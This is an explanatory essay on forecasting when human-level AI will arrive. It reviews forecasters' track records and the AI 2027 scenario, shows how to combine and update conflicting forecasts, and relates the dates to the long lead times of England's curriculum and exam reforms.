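The best evidence that forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress comes from a 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts 172 questions about threats to humanity and related technology. By 2025 it knew the answers to 38 of them, and it reported the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of the questions were about how well AI would do on tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

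| Test | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple choice in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

AI reached the Olympiad standard in July 2025. A forecaster who had given this a 2.3% chance would have a Brier score of 0.95 on the question, close to the worst possible, and one who had given it 8.6% would score 0.84. A single miss of this size would prove little, since unlikely things do happen, but here there were four in the same direction. These mistakes aren't independent, because all four outcomes depended on the same improvement in language models, and anyone who underestimated it was bound to be wrong on every question in the table.

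The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost between $3.50 and $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public.

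Individual forecasters couldn't beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but even the median didn't beat the trend rule. This is only modest support for extrapolating trends, because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't occur, which is where such rules do best.

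The institute's newer panel, LEAP, has already made a similar mistake. In late 2025 its members forecast the best score AI would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The miss is less dramatic than it sounds because, as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five. Earlier models had each solved one, but together they had solved three different problems. A quarter of the superforecasters also did much better than the median, expecting at least 60% by 2030.

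Researchers in AI Impacts' 2016 survey expected AI to be able to write a good high-school essay by 2026. Chatbots could do it by 2023, which affected schools directly.

Forecasts based on models can also underestimate progress. A retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader comment on Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading of *AI 2027*, finds that Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological-anchors forecast was about right on companies' spending and the price of computing power. But she assumed that methods would become 30% more efficient each year, and they improved by 200% a year. Over five years, efficiency grows 3.7-fold at the first rate and 243-fold at the second. Cotra had taken her figure mainly from a study of one image-recognition task, on which the easy gains had already been made, and had said it was the number she trusted least.

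Forecasts about the same kind of event can be too early or too late. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts, includes Aidan McLau's 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. None did. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. If the proof holds up, McLau was about a year too early, while the experts had allowed 14 years for something that took one year. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem for which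 mathematicians seldom try to predict a solution date, because it needs a new insight and not just more work.

### How *AI 2027* has fared

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might advance until it exceeded human ability. It gave many figures and dates, so its authors could check it against events. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared 15 of its numerical predictions with what had happened and calculated how fast progress had been relative to the scenario. For example, the scenario predicted that OpenAI's valuation would rise from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. It reached $500 billion in October, after six months instead of two, so progress on that measure was about a third as fast as predicted.

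Overall they put the pace at roughly 65%. At that speed, something the scenario placed 24 months after publication would take 37 months. Their individual results varied a great deal:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached only 74.5%.
- OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
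- METR's 80% time horizon for coding grew at 1.04 times the pace of the model behind the scenario. But the authors had originally published a graph with an error in it, and measured against that graph the pace was 0.66.

The 65% figure depends on how the authors averaged the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, so the authors grouped them all by type before combining them. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

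In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, and used 75% to project dates. Part of that rise may come from dropping the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which include the miss on SWE-bench. They acknowledged that their largest numerical error was in predicting public attention to AI, and that China had not merged its AI projects under state control by mid-2026, although it does in their story.

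The measure furthest behind was how much AI was speeding up AI research. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, one of the graders said this was mostly because they had revised their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of the scenario. But by November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Both judgements rest on rough estimates of something very hard to measure, so the large swing in nine months may reflect changes in the estimates as much as changes in AI.

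The title also misleads people about what the authors believed. The story's dates were close to the year most of them considered most likely, but Lifland's median for an AI that could take over coding was 2030. Their model at the time gave December 2028, and he had moved his estimate later to allow for possible errors in the model. In August 2026 he thought that had been the right decision.

### From benchmarks to human-level AI

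The predictions that failed before 2012 were for human-level AI, while recent forecasters have mostly expected AI to do well on particular tests later than it did. These errors don't cancel out because they concern different things, and someone who underestimated AI at mathematics hasn't necessarily predicted human-level AI too late.

People can agree about future benchmark scores and still give very different dates for HLMI. Epoch AI points out that some forecasters expect a long wait because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to how far AI still has to go, not because they expect scores to rise slowly. In Epoch's data, those who expected HLMI before 2030 did tend to forecast higher scores. But predicting scores correctly doesn't show whether benchmarks are a good guide to when HLMI will arrive.

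The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their views on the risks to humanity by 2100, and found almost no connection. The comparison did not cover dates for human-level AI, but past accuracy is similarly hard to use for judging those forecasts. One tournament question due to be settled in 2030 is more closely related to those dates. It is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%.

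*AI 2027* looks much more accurate on some measures than on others. Its authors used METR's tests and found coding time horizons about on schedule. Naam looked at AI's work inside two companies and found that it succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards. He estimated that the scenario had overestimated the length of real tasks AI could do more than a hundredfold. The authors had expected some gap, because METR times people who are new to a project, and people who know it may work up to ten times faster. That leaves a further factor of ten unexplained. Evidence from ordinary work is the better guide for a school system, but there is far less of it and it covers only a few companies.

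### What forecasters stand to gain

A company leader who says that human-level AI is close makes the company look more valuable to investors and recruits. Anthropic has predicted what it calls powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this about a 6% chance, well before the events of November 2026. Redwood gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but wanted a more exact definition and some intermediate predictions that people could check first. LEAP's experts also expect far slower progress than the laboratories' leaders do, but they underestimated progress on programming tests, so the disagreement doesn't show who is right.

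Sceptics have reputations to protect as well. Someone who has said for years that the current approach won't work has a reason to look for what each new system can't do. Sceptics can best answer that suspicion by making predictions that could turn out to be wrong, as Gary Marcus has done. He and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage agreed on a list of tasks, and Marcus predicted that no single system would manage more than four of them by the end of 2025.

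People who campaign for AI safety are more likely to get attention and funding if danger seems near, and many of them know each other well. Mother Jones notes that Cotra, who works at METR, is married to Paul Christiano, a board member at OpenAI. METR takes no money from AI laboratories, but it needs their permission to study them from inside. It disclosed that during the investigation Anthropic offered a job to one co-author of its report, who declined. Under METR's new rules, anyone in that position would have to withdraw from the project.

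A claim deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interest. In November 2026 OpenAI published richer data than METR had been able to publish on Anthropic, and found only a small increase in the rate of its models' progress. A company that wanted to impress investors would have preferred a larger number, but one facing calls for regulation might welcome a small one, so this test needs care. Armstrong and Sotala suggest the simpler habit of imagining the same forecast coming from somebody quite different, such as the investor Warren Buffett or the Archbishop of Canterbury. If it suddenly seems much less convincing, the reader was relying on the original forecaster's name.

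### A checklist for planners

School planners can't rerun a forecaster's model, but they can ask six questions about any published forecast. The table does this for the November 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues and for Elon Musk's 2024 prediction that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", which *2025 in AI predictions* marks as mostly false.

| Question | Lifland and colleagues | Musk |
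|---|---|---|
| Does it define the event? | Yes, AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | No, "smarter" could mean many things |
| Does it spread probability over the years? | Yes, including a 35% to 65% chance before 2028 | No, only "probably" |
| Does it explain the method? | Yes, several models, with their weaknesses | No |
| Has anyone scored earlier forecasts? | Yes, though the authors graded themselves | Yes, this one failed |
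| Does it come with dated updates and reasons? | Yes, in April, August and November 2026 | No, it is a single remark |
| Are the forecaster's interests in the open? | Largely, as the authors call for a pause in the same post | Partly, as he is well known to run an AI company |

It matters how and why forecasters update their dates, not just whether they do. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier after a year of moving them later, and they listed their reasons each time. A forecaster who only ever moves dates in one direction may be following fashion or defending a position. But frequent changes also show how unstable a forecast is, and a school system that rewrote its plans after every update would never finish one. In August, for example, Kokotajlo gave even odds to a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November the whole group thought it likely in 2027.

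A forecast that does well on these questions is easier to check, but it can still be wrong. LEAP also defines its event, publishes a range of probabilities, explains its method and reports its own mistakes. Yet its experts' overall median for AGI is about 2057, roughly 30 years later than the dates Lifland and colleagues now consider likely.

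## Combining forecasts that disagree

A planner who has checked how forecasters define, explain and score their dates will still have several dates she can't rule out. She can combine the forecasts into a single distribution, so that her plan doesn't depend on the forecaster she finds most convincing being right. To do that, she needs to know which forecasters disagree about AI itself and which are just predicting different events.

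### Seven positions

| Who | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | AI is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | Most likely 2026 or 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 27% by the end of 2028; median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Andrej Karpathy | AI agents work properly | About 2035 |
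| Toby Ord | AI could take over the world and doubles the pace of science and technology | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years ahead |
| Ege Erdil | AI fully automates remote work | Median about 2045 |
| Gary Marcus | AI is as resourceful and reliable as people | Not yet, even with GPT-6 Astra |
| Yann LeCun | AI reaches human-level intelligence | Not by way of large language models |

Amodei ties his date to scale, and said in January 2025 that such AI would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. A month later, according to Forethought, he said AI would resemble a country of highly intelligent people "almost certainly no later than 2030". MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026) contrasts his view with findings that AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. It also mentions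 METR's evidence that AI can go from almost never to almost always succeeding at a task within a few years.

Kokotajlo relies on trends in AI's performance and in what people pay for it. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), he estimates that automating the whole economy would be worth about $40 trillion a year, and expects human-level AI to arrive well before AI companies earn that much. He adds that sceptics have named one barrier to deep learning, the method behind today's systems, after another, and that researchers have overcome each within a couple of years.

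Ord gives more weight to a possible slowdown. If extra computing power hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, he thinks progress may have to wait for new ideas. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, expects remote work to take about 20 years to automate fully. He doubts that AI can set off an explosion of progress just by improving its own software. He also expects difficulty with abilities that people use without effort, which are often the hardest to automate. Erdil points out that most people would consider even his date early, and that the economist William Nordhaus thinks it could take more than a century.

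Karpathy, a well-known AI programmer, said in October 2025 that AI agents didn't yet work and would need another decade. Two months later he tried some new ones and wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer." *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (Wiblin, 2026) uses this as an example of how suddenly opinion changed. But the second remark was about programming, so Karpathy could still expect other kinds of work to take ten years.

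Marcus thinks current systems are too unreliable. LeCun, who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). If he is right, extending the trend in those models won't show when AI will reach that level, because the date depends on when someone makes another approach work.

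### Disagreements about facts and about words

People who give different dates for the same event must disagree about the facts. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that were fully remote at the time. Their medians were 4, 13 and 40 years away, respectively, though each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject.

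Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland work together and share a model and a definition, but in January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AI as good as top experts was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). In its reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project attributed part of their disagreement over the automated coder to their estimates of how quickly METR's time horizon doubles, with medians of 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 months for Lifland.

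Lifland and Erdil disagree about what benchmarks show, which Epoch AI calls a crucial difference between their timelines. Higher scores can't settle that argument, so evidence outside the tests is more useful. At the end of 2024, the median forecaster in Epoch AI's data expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined revenue rate of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but they reached $30.4 billion. This suggests that customers found AI useful sooner than expected, even by a group with mostly early timelines. But people will pay for a tool that does part of a job, so revenue is weak evidence about when AI will do all of it.

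Other gaps in the table come at least partly from definitions. Amodei's AI has to beat almost all people, while Kokotajlo's has to match the best experts, so one person could consistently give Amodei's event an earlier date. Ord's event also requires a change in the world, and an AI that matched every expert could still need years to double the pace of science, because laboratories take time to build and experiments take time to run. Karpathy's agents could work well without matching people at everything. Marcus and those who say AGI has arrived also disagree largely about what "AGI" means.

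### Ord's case for a wide forecast

Ord thinks planners should stop asking whether the early or the late camp is right. His argument in *Broad Timelines* has three steps:

1. Well-informed people disagree by decades about when transformative AI will arrive.
2. Nobody is in a good position to tell which of them sees the matter most clearly.
3. Anyone who can't tell which of several views is right should give each of them some probability, which produces a wide distribution.

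To support the first step, Ord argues that the disagreement isn't due to stubbornness. He cites the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, who observed that before ChatGPT, "short" timelines meant 10 to 20 years, while people with "long" timelines saw no sign that AGI would arrive within 30 years. Many defenders of long timelines now say 10 or 20 years. Both sides have moved their estimates earlier in response to the evidence, but they remain far apart.

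The second step relies on the experts coming from different fields and using different evidence and rules of thumb, which no one person can fully assess. Someone with a narrow forecast has to assume that her equals are very unlikely to see things more clearly than she does, whereas Ord says they do half the time.

He adds that many of the experts' individual forecasts are wide. Even Kokotajlo's 80% interval is more than 20 years wide. In a collection of leading estimates that Epoch AI published in 2023, every 80% interval covered at least 50 years.

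Forecasters' past revisions also support him. Kokotajlo's stated views in 2018 imply a median of roughly 2070. By the end of 2022 his median was 2027, and by January 2026 it had moved later, to the end of 2030. Lifland's median went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, and then to 2035 that November. A planner who had used either man's median as a fixed date would have had to move it by decades within a few years.

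### How well the argument holds up

The experts' forecasts aren't independent, because the experts read the same test results, talk to one another, and sometimes adopt each other's numbers. In one case that Lifland and colleagues describe, surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that the benefit programmers got from AI was doubling about every 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used five months instead, partly because Lifland and another researcher he respects thought growth was slower. A planner who counts the three researchers' views as separate opinions counts some of the same judgement more than once.

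Agreement among forecasters is much weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. If the errors of *n* forecasters have an average correlation of *r*, their average forecast is about as reliable as that of *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasters. Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. Agreement between methods needs the same caution. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident in August because three ways of forecasting the automated coder gave him nearly the same date. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, and the group admits that it may have unconsciously chosen inputs that fitted its existing views.

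Experts who rely on the same evidence may share a mistake, in which case the true date could lie outside the whole range of their forecasts. Shared evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt the crowd's precision, and a planner should, if anything, widen her distribution.

A better objection is that some people deserve more trust than others. Ord's "half the time" is only right for two people of equal skill. If a planner had good reason to think that Kokotajlo was four times as likely as Erdil to be right, she should weight their views 80% and 20%, and her forecast would be narrower than one with equal weights. Such a reason is hard to find. Short-term track records haven't shown whether the early camp or the late one is more accurate, so the weights have to rest partly on judgement. Ord's argument still holds with unequal weights, as long as no serious view gets a weight near zero.

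Very wide forecasts can still be useful, because many decisions need only the chance that AI will arrive before a particular date. Ord gives the example of a book that would take five years to have an effect. He sees about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within that time, so even if such AI would make the book worthless, the project keeps roughly 80% of its value. A wide forecast is little help to someone choosing between 2031 and 2032, but a planner whose project only makes sense in one of those years should probably redesign it.

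### A worked mixture for 2050

One way to combine several forecasts into a wide one is a mixture, which is a weighted average of their probabilities for the same date. Ord suggests doing this with the 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil. This example uses newer figures from Kokotajlo, Ord and the LEAP panel's experts for the chance that AI will match human thinking across the board by 2050.

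Kokotajlo's distribution reaches 90% some time after 2050, so his figure for 2050 must be a little lower. The example uses an estimate of 88%, which may not be exactly what he meant. The LEAP figure is 40%, which allows for the 20% chance the experts give that the panel won't agree on AGI this century.

Ord's figure takes more work because he gives only his median and 80% interval. His forecast has a long tail of late dates, and a lognormal curve is a simple curve with that shape. The chance that AI will have arrived within *t* years is then

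P(*t*) = Φ(ln(*t* ÷ 12) ÷ σ)

Here 12 is the number of years from 2026 to Ord's median of 2038, σ sets the width of the curve, and Φ converts a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve into a probability. Ord gives a 90% probability to the next 100 years, and Φ reaches 90% at 1.28, so σ is ln(100 ÷ 12) ÷ 1.28, or about 1.65. For 2050, *t* is 24, and ln(24 ÷ 12) ÷ 1.65 is 0.42, which Φ converts to a probability of 66%.

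The curve fits Ord's later dates better than his early ones. It puts the 10% mark less than a year and a half away, while Ord puts it three years away. This mismatch matters little for 2050, because that year falls after his median.

The table shows the mixture with three sets of weights.

| Weights | Kokotajlo (88%) | Ord (66%) | LEAP experts (40%) | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | **65%** |
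| More on early dates | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | **72%** |
| More on late dates | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | **57%** |

In the second row, for example, the sum is 0.5 × 88 + 0.3 × 66 + 0.2 × 40 = 71.8. Reversing the order of the weights changes the answer by 15 percentage points, much less than the 48-point gap between Kokotajlo's forecast and the panel's. A planner who can't decide whom to trust more can still say that all three sets of weights make arrival by 2050 more likely than not.

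That conclusion depends heavily on whose forecasts are combined. If the planner adds a sceptic who gives a 10% chance by 2050 and weights all four forecasts equally, the result falls from 65% to 51%. LeCun and Marcus are hard to include because an objection to the current approach isn't a probability. Leaving such people out gives them a weight of zero, so a planner who takes them seriously should choose a number for them and say that she did.

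The three forecasts also define the event differently, so 65% only illustrates the method and isn't a proper estimate. Kokotajlo forecasts AI that matches top experts, Ord forecasts AI that transforms the world, and the LEAP experts forecast when most of their panel will agree that AI outperforms top professionals. In most respects, all of these are harder to reach than AI that matches a well-educated adult, so the chance of human-level AI by 2050 might be higher than the mixture implies. But an AI could transform science while lacking some ordinary human ability, in which case human-level AI would come later than Ord's event.

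### What an average year hides

Averaging the three median years would be easier. Kokotajlo's is 2030, Ord's is 2038 and the LEAP experts' is about 2057, so the average is about 2042. A school system might then plan for "the early 2040s".

Three forecasters who were all nearly certain of a date between 2040 and 2044 could produce the same average year, yet they would see almost no chance of arrival before 2031 or after 2050. The average therefore doesn't show how likely those two outcomes are, and the equally weighted mixture gives them more than half of its probability. Kokotajlo gives about a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2030, and Ord gives about 20%. If the LEAP experts would give 5%, which is a guess, the mixture gives 25%. It also gives a 35% chance of no arrival by 2050.

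The average year isn't the mixture's median. By 2039, Kokotajlo's probability is a little under 80%, Ord's is about 52% and the panel's is 20%, so the mixture has already reached 50%. Averaging years also doesn't work for a forecaster who thinks human-level AI will probably never arrive, because she has no median year. She can still give a probability for 2050.

### When and how to update

When a forecaster publishes new figures, the planner replaces that forecaster's old probabilities in the mixture. If events show that one forecast was better than another, she multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability that forecaster gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1.

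Suppose none of the three events has happened by the end of 2030. Kokotajlo had given that outcome 50%, Ord 80% and the LEAP experts 95% (again using the guess of 5%). We also have to remove the years that have passed from each forecast. For Kokotajlo, 38 of the remaining 50 percentage points fall between 2031 and 2050, so his probability for the event by 2050 becomes 38 ÷ 50, or 76%.

| Forecast | Weight before | Weight after | Chance by 2050, before | Chance by 2050, after |
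|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 33% | 22% | 88% | 76% |
| Ord | 33% | 36% | 66% | 58% |
| LEAP experts | 33% | 42% | 40% | 37% |
| **Mixture** | | | **65%** | **53%** |

A few quiet years should therefore lower the 2050 figure considerably, though they wouldn't prove Kokotajlo wrong. They might also leave him less certain about the date. The AI Futures Project told a reader that slower progress than expected could increase its uncertainty, because the remaining probability would spread over more distant years.

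Evidence of faster progress works in the opposite direction. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a bit below 30%, mainly because AI had become much better at large programming tasks that are easy to check. The odds rose from about 0.18:1 to about 0.4:1, which in effect treats the new evidence as more than twice as likely if automation comes by then than if it doesn't. The paper also warns that its guesses changed with further thought, so a planner shouldn't read much into a small revision.

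She should avoid counting the same news twice. When METR publishes a striking result, Kokotajlo will probably take it into account in his next forecast. If she also increases his weight because of that result, the same result shifts her mixture twice. The safest routine is to replace the forecasts once a year and change the weights only after a forecast has been tested against events. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor* (2026) tracks how the medians of well-known forecasters have changed since 2023, which makes the yearly replacement easier.

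Old and new forecasts are also comparable only if they use the same kind of figure. In early 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later, but some compared his old most likely year, 2027, with his new median of around 2030. His median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved it about a year and a half earlier.

A forecast's assumptions can also change. Until August 2026, the AI Futures forecasters hadn't agreed on whether to allow for a deliberate slowdown, and since then they have left it out. A planner who uses the newer figures has to adjust for a slowdown herself, but the adjustment may be small for 2050. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have published a plan for the United States and China to slow AI down together, and they give something like it a 5% to 20% chance. Even in that scenario, AI as good as top experts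 arrives in the mid-2030s.

Much of the news about early dates will barely affect the combined forecast for 2050. Because the three forecasts have equal weight, one has to change by 15 percentage points to move the combined figure by five, and Kokotajlo's 88% can rise by at most 12. If he became certain that AI would arrive by 2028, the combined chance by 2050 would rise from 65% to 69%, but the chance by the end of 2030 would rise from 25% to 42%.

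## What "only decades away" means for a child now at school

The equally weighted mixture gives human-level AI about a 65% chance of arriving by 2050, which is soon enough to matter to a child now at school. A five-year-old in 2026 will be 29 in 2050. If she works from 18 until 67, she will still have 38 of her 49 working years left.

The table repeats the calculation for a pupil of 16 and a teacher of 25. It also adds Toby Ord's median date of 2038 and the LEAP experts' median of about 2057. The bottom row uses the LEAP experts' overall chances and assumes that the probability rises steadily from 2065 to the end of the century.

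| | Child of 5 | Pupil of 16 | Teacher of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns 67 in | 2088 | 2077 | 2068 |
| If AI comes in 2038 | Aged 17, 49 working years ahead | Aged 28, 39 ahead | Aged 37, 30 ahead |
| If AI comes in 2050 | Aged 29, 38 ahead | Aged 40, 27 ahead | Aged 49, 18 ahead |
| If AI comes in 2057 | Aged 36, 31 ahead | Aged 47, 20 ahead | Aged 56, 11 ahead |
| Chance of AGI by the year they turn 67 (LEAP experts) | 74% | 67% | 62% |

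Even on the LEAP experts' figures, AGI is more likely than not to arrive before the teacher retires. Some published dates fall after all three careers would have ended. In AI Impacts' latest survey, researchers gave the full automation of labour an even chance by 2098, when the child would be 77. "Working years" here means only the years in which she would normally expect to have a job. If AI took over every job, her education would still matter to how she spent those years.

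### How long a decision takes to reach pupils

England is rewriting its national curriculum, which sets out what pupils should learn from ages 5 to 16. A panel led by Professor Becky Francis delivered its final report in November 2025. The government responded the same day, promising to publish a new curriculum in 2027 for first teaching in 2028 (Parallel Parliament, *Curriculum and Assessment Review*, 2025). Updated GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16, would follow from 2029.

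The timetable has already slipped. The original plan, in *New curriculum to give young people the skills for life and work*, was to publish the final curriculum by spring 2027 and give schools four terms to prepare. In June 2026 a minister expected to open a consultation on the draft in September, according to Parallel Parliament's *Curriculum* (2026). By mid-October the government had postponed it, as Tes' *National curriculum consultation delayed until ‘later this year’* (2026) reported. It opened on 30 November, and The Key's *National Curriculum for 2028* (2026) gives 7 February 2027 as the deadline for replies. The Department for Education's *New curriculum makes school unmissable and builds vital skills* (2026) now promises the final version for summer 2027, but schools must still start teaching it in September 2028, which leaves them about three terms to prepare. The government also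 rejected a phased introduction as too disruptive, according to the Chartered College of Teaching's *Curriculum and Assessment Review*, so schools can't spread the work over several years.

Exams take longer to change. Media Drum World's *Spelling tests for 11-year-olds to go and GCSEs cut by three hours* (2026) reports that the first updated GCSE courses will begin in September 2029, with more from 2030, and that the department expects the first assessments in 2030–31. The first pupils to take them are now in Year 7, aged 11 or 12. The first to follow the new curriculum all the way through will enter Year 1 in September 2028 and finish Year 11 in summer 2039. The review will therefore have its full effect on pupils nearly 14 years after its report, and the year after Ord's median date for transformative AI.

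Removing a test is quicker than adding one. In November 2026 ministers proposed making the spelling and grammar test for 11-year-olds optional, and schools could be free to drop it in 2027–28. A new reading check for Year 8 has to go through a pilot in 2028–29 before it becomes compulsory the following year. A new GCSE takes even longer. The government confirmed in March 2025 that it would develop one in natural history once the Francis review was over, and the consultation on its content closed only in September 2026, according to the Department for Education's *GCSE natural history proposed subject content*.

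Even small changes to existing exams take time. Ofqual's *Response to Department for Education steer letter* discusses a decision to let pupils use the standard formulae and equations in maths and science GCSEs from 2028, instead of memorising them. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, still had to hold a consultation, and the arrangement lasts only until new courses replace the current ones.

A new subject on the official curriculum may also never reach many classrooms. Financial education joined England's secondary curriculum in 2014, and its best-known campaigner, Martin Lewis, thought the job was done. He explains in the Department for Education's *Major National Curriculum overhaul* (2026) that the requirement didn't bind academies and free schools (state schools with more independence), and that many schools lacked the time and materials. Only one in three pupils remember any such lessons.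 Some may have forgotten them, so the share who were taught may be higher, but this is still a poor result after 12 years. The government now plans to make the subject compulsory in all state schools.

The government wants new GCSEs in areas such as engineering and robotics, data and AI. ITPro's *AI to become GCSE subject under national curriculum overhaul* reports that Matt Wrack, who leads the teachers' union NASUWT, asked who would teach the new subjects, who would pay and where schools would find the time. A school can retrain some of its current staff, but most of the teachers it will have in five years probably work there already.

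Many of these decisions will still affect schools in 2040:

| Decision | When it reaches pupils | Position in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| New national curriculum | September 2028 | Still in force if it lasts 14 years, like the one from 2014 |
| Updated GCSEs | First courses in 2029, first exams by 2031 | Probably still in use, and the first pupils to take them are about 25 |
| Textbooks for the new curriculum | From 2028, since publishers won't have the final text until summer 2027 | Easy to replace, but the new books would cover the same curriculum |
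| Hiring a teacher of 25 | At once | The teacher is 39 and could work for another 28 years |
| A school building that opens in 2030 | 2030 | Ten years old |

Buildings last longest. In 2023 the government told more than 100 schools in England to close buildings, or parts of them, because they contained a lightweight concrete that builders mostly used between the 1950s and the 1990s. A building designed for classes of 30 will still be there if teaching changes, though moving its walls costs a school less than replacing its staff.

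### Why a late date can still be a reason to plan now

The case for planning early rests on two facts and a conclusion:

1. An event a few decades away falls within the working lives of children now at school.
2. Schools take many years to change what and how they teach.
3. A school system that waits until the date is certain will therefore act too late for those children.

People who worried about AI were already reasoning this way before ChatGPT, when few experts expected human-level AI soon. Helen Toner (2025) described that debate in an April essay in her newsletter, *Rising Tide*, subtitled "The prospect of reaching human-level AI in the 2030s should be jarring." As recently as 2016, one writer needed 8,500 words to defend the claim that advanced AI had just over a 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

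Toner recounts that people who then had "short" timelines thought even a chance of advanced AI within 10 or 20 years was reason enough to start preparing immediately, since preparation could take decades. Their opponents expected advanced AI to take much longer and thought preparing would waste time. Neither side disputed that such an important technology deserved preparation if it might be only 20 years away.

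Many people who now call human-level AI "decades away" accept roughly the date that was once considered alarming, but are as relaxed as those who expected it much later. They may have good reasons to be relaxed, but the date alone isn't one. Toner's history needs care when applied to schools, because the preparations she lists are safety research, international agreements and better security at AI companies, and a slow start on a treaty could do far more damage than a slow start on a syllabus. Her account supports planning in education only because schools also take many years to change.

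A reader of the essay objected that timelines have shortened only among Toner's contacts in technology. Two months earlier, someone had asked a room of leading computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them. They laughed, and one replied, "not in our lifetimes". The reader accepted that the physicists might not know the latest AI, but thought it equally possible that AI researchers don't know how hard physics is. If the physicists were right, schools would be justified in leaving human-level AI out of their plans, because "not in our lifetimes" is a much stronger claim than "decades away".

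Forecasts can also change faster than schools do. According to Forethought, the average Metaculus forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years. England takes more than five years to get from a review to the first new exams. AGI could look remote when officials start drafting and close by the time pupils sit the papers, although forecasts can also shift to later dates, as Daniel Kokotajlo's did in 2025.

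In *Anticipating the future*, Goodburn, who runs a specialist maths school, points out that anyone who designs a course is already predicting which knowledge will be useful. He thinks schools should look further ahead because people tend to overestimate what technology will do in a year and underestimate what it will do over several decades. The first half of that rule has not held up well for AI lately, since forecasters badly underestimated how soon it would pass particular tests. That gives schools another reason to look ahead, but it also makes the near future harder to dismiss.

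### Whether waiting really means acting too late

Ord expects the uncertainty to last until transformative AI is almost here, when governments will have time only for the crudest responses. English schools went through a response of that kind in March 2020, when the government cancelled the summer's exams because of Covid-19. Ofqual used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers had proposed, and ministers abandoned it four days after the A-level results came out. Schools can change quickly when they must, but the results can be bad.

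Still, the government can wait a while. If it knew that human-level AI would arrive in 2050, and considered only that date, it could do nothing for ten years. England's lead time is nearly 14 years, so a review could report as late as November 2036 and the first pupils to follow its curriculum from start to finish would leave Year 11 in summer 2050.

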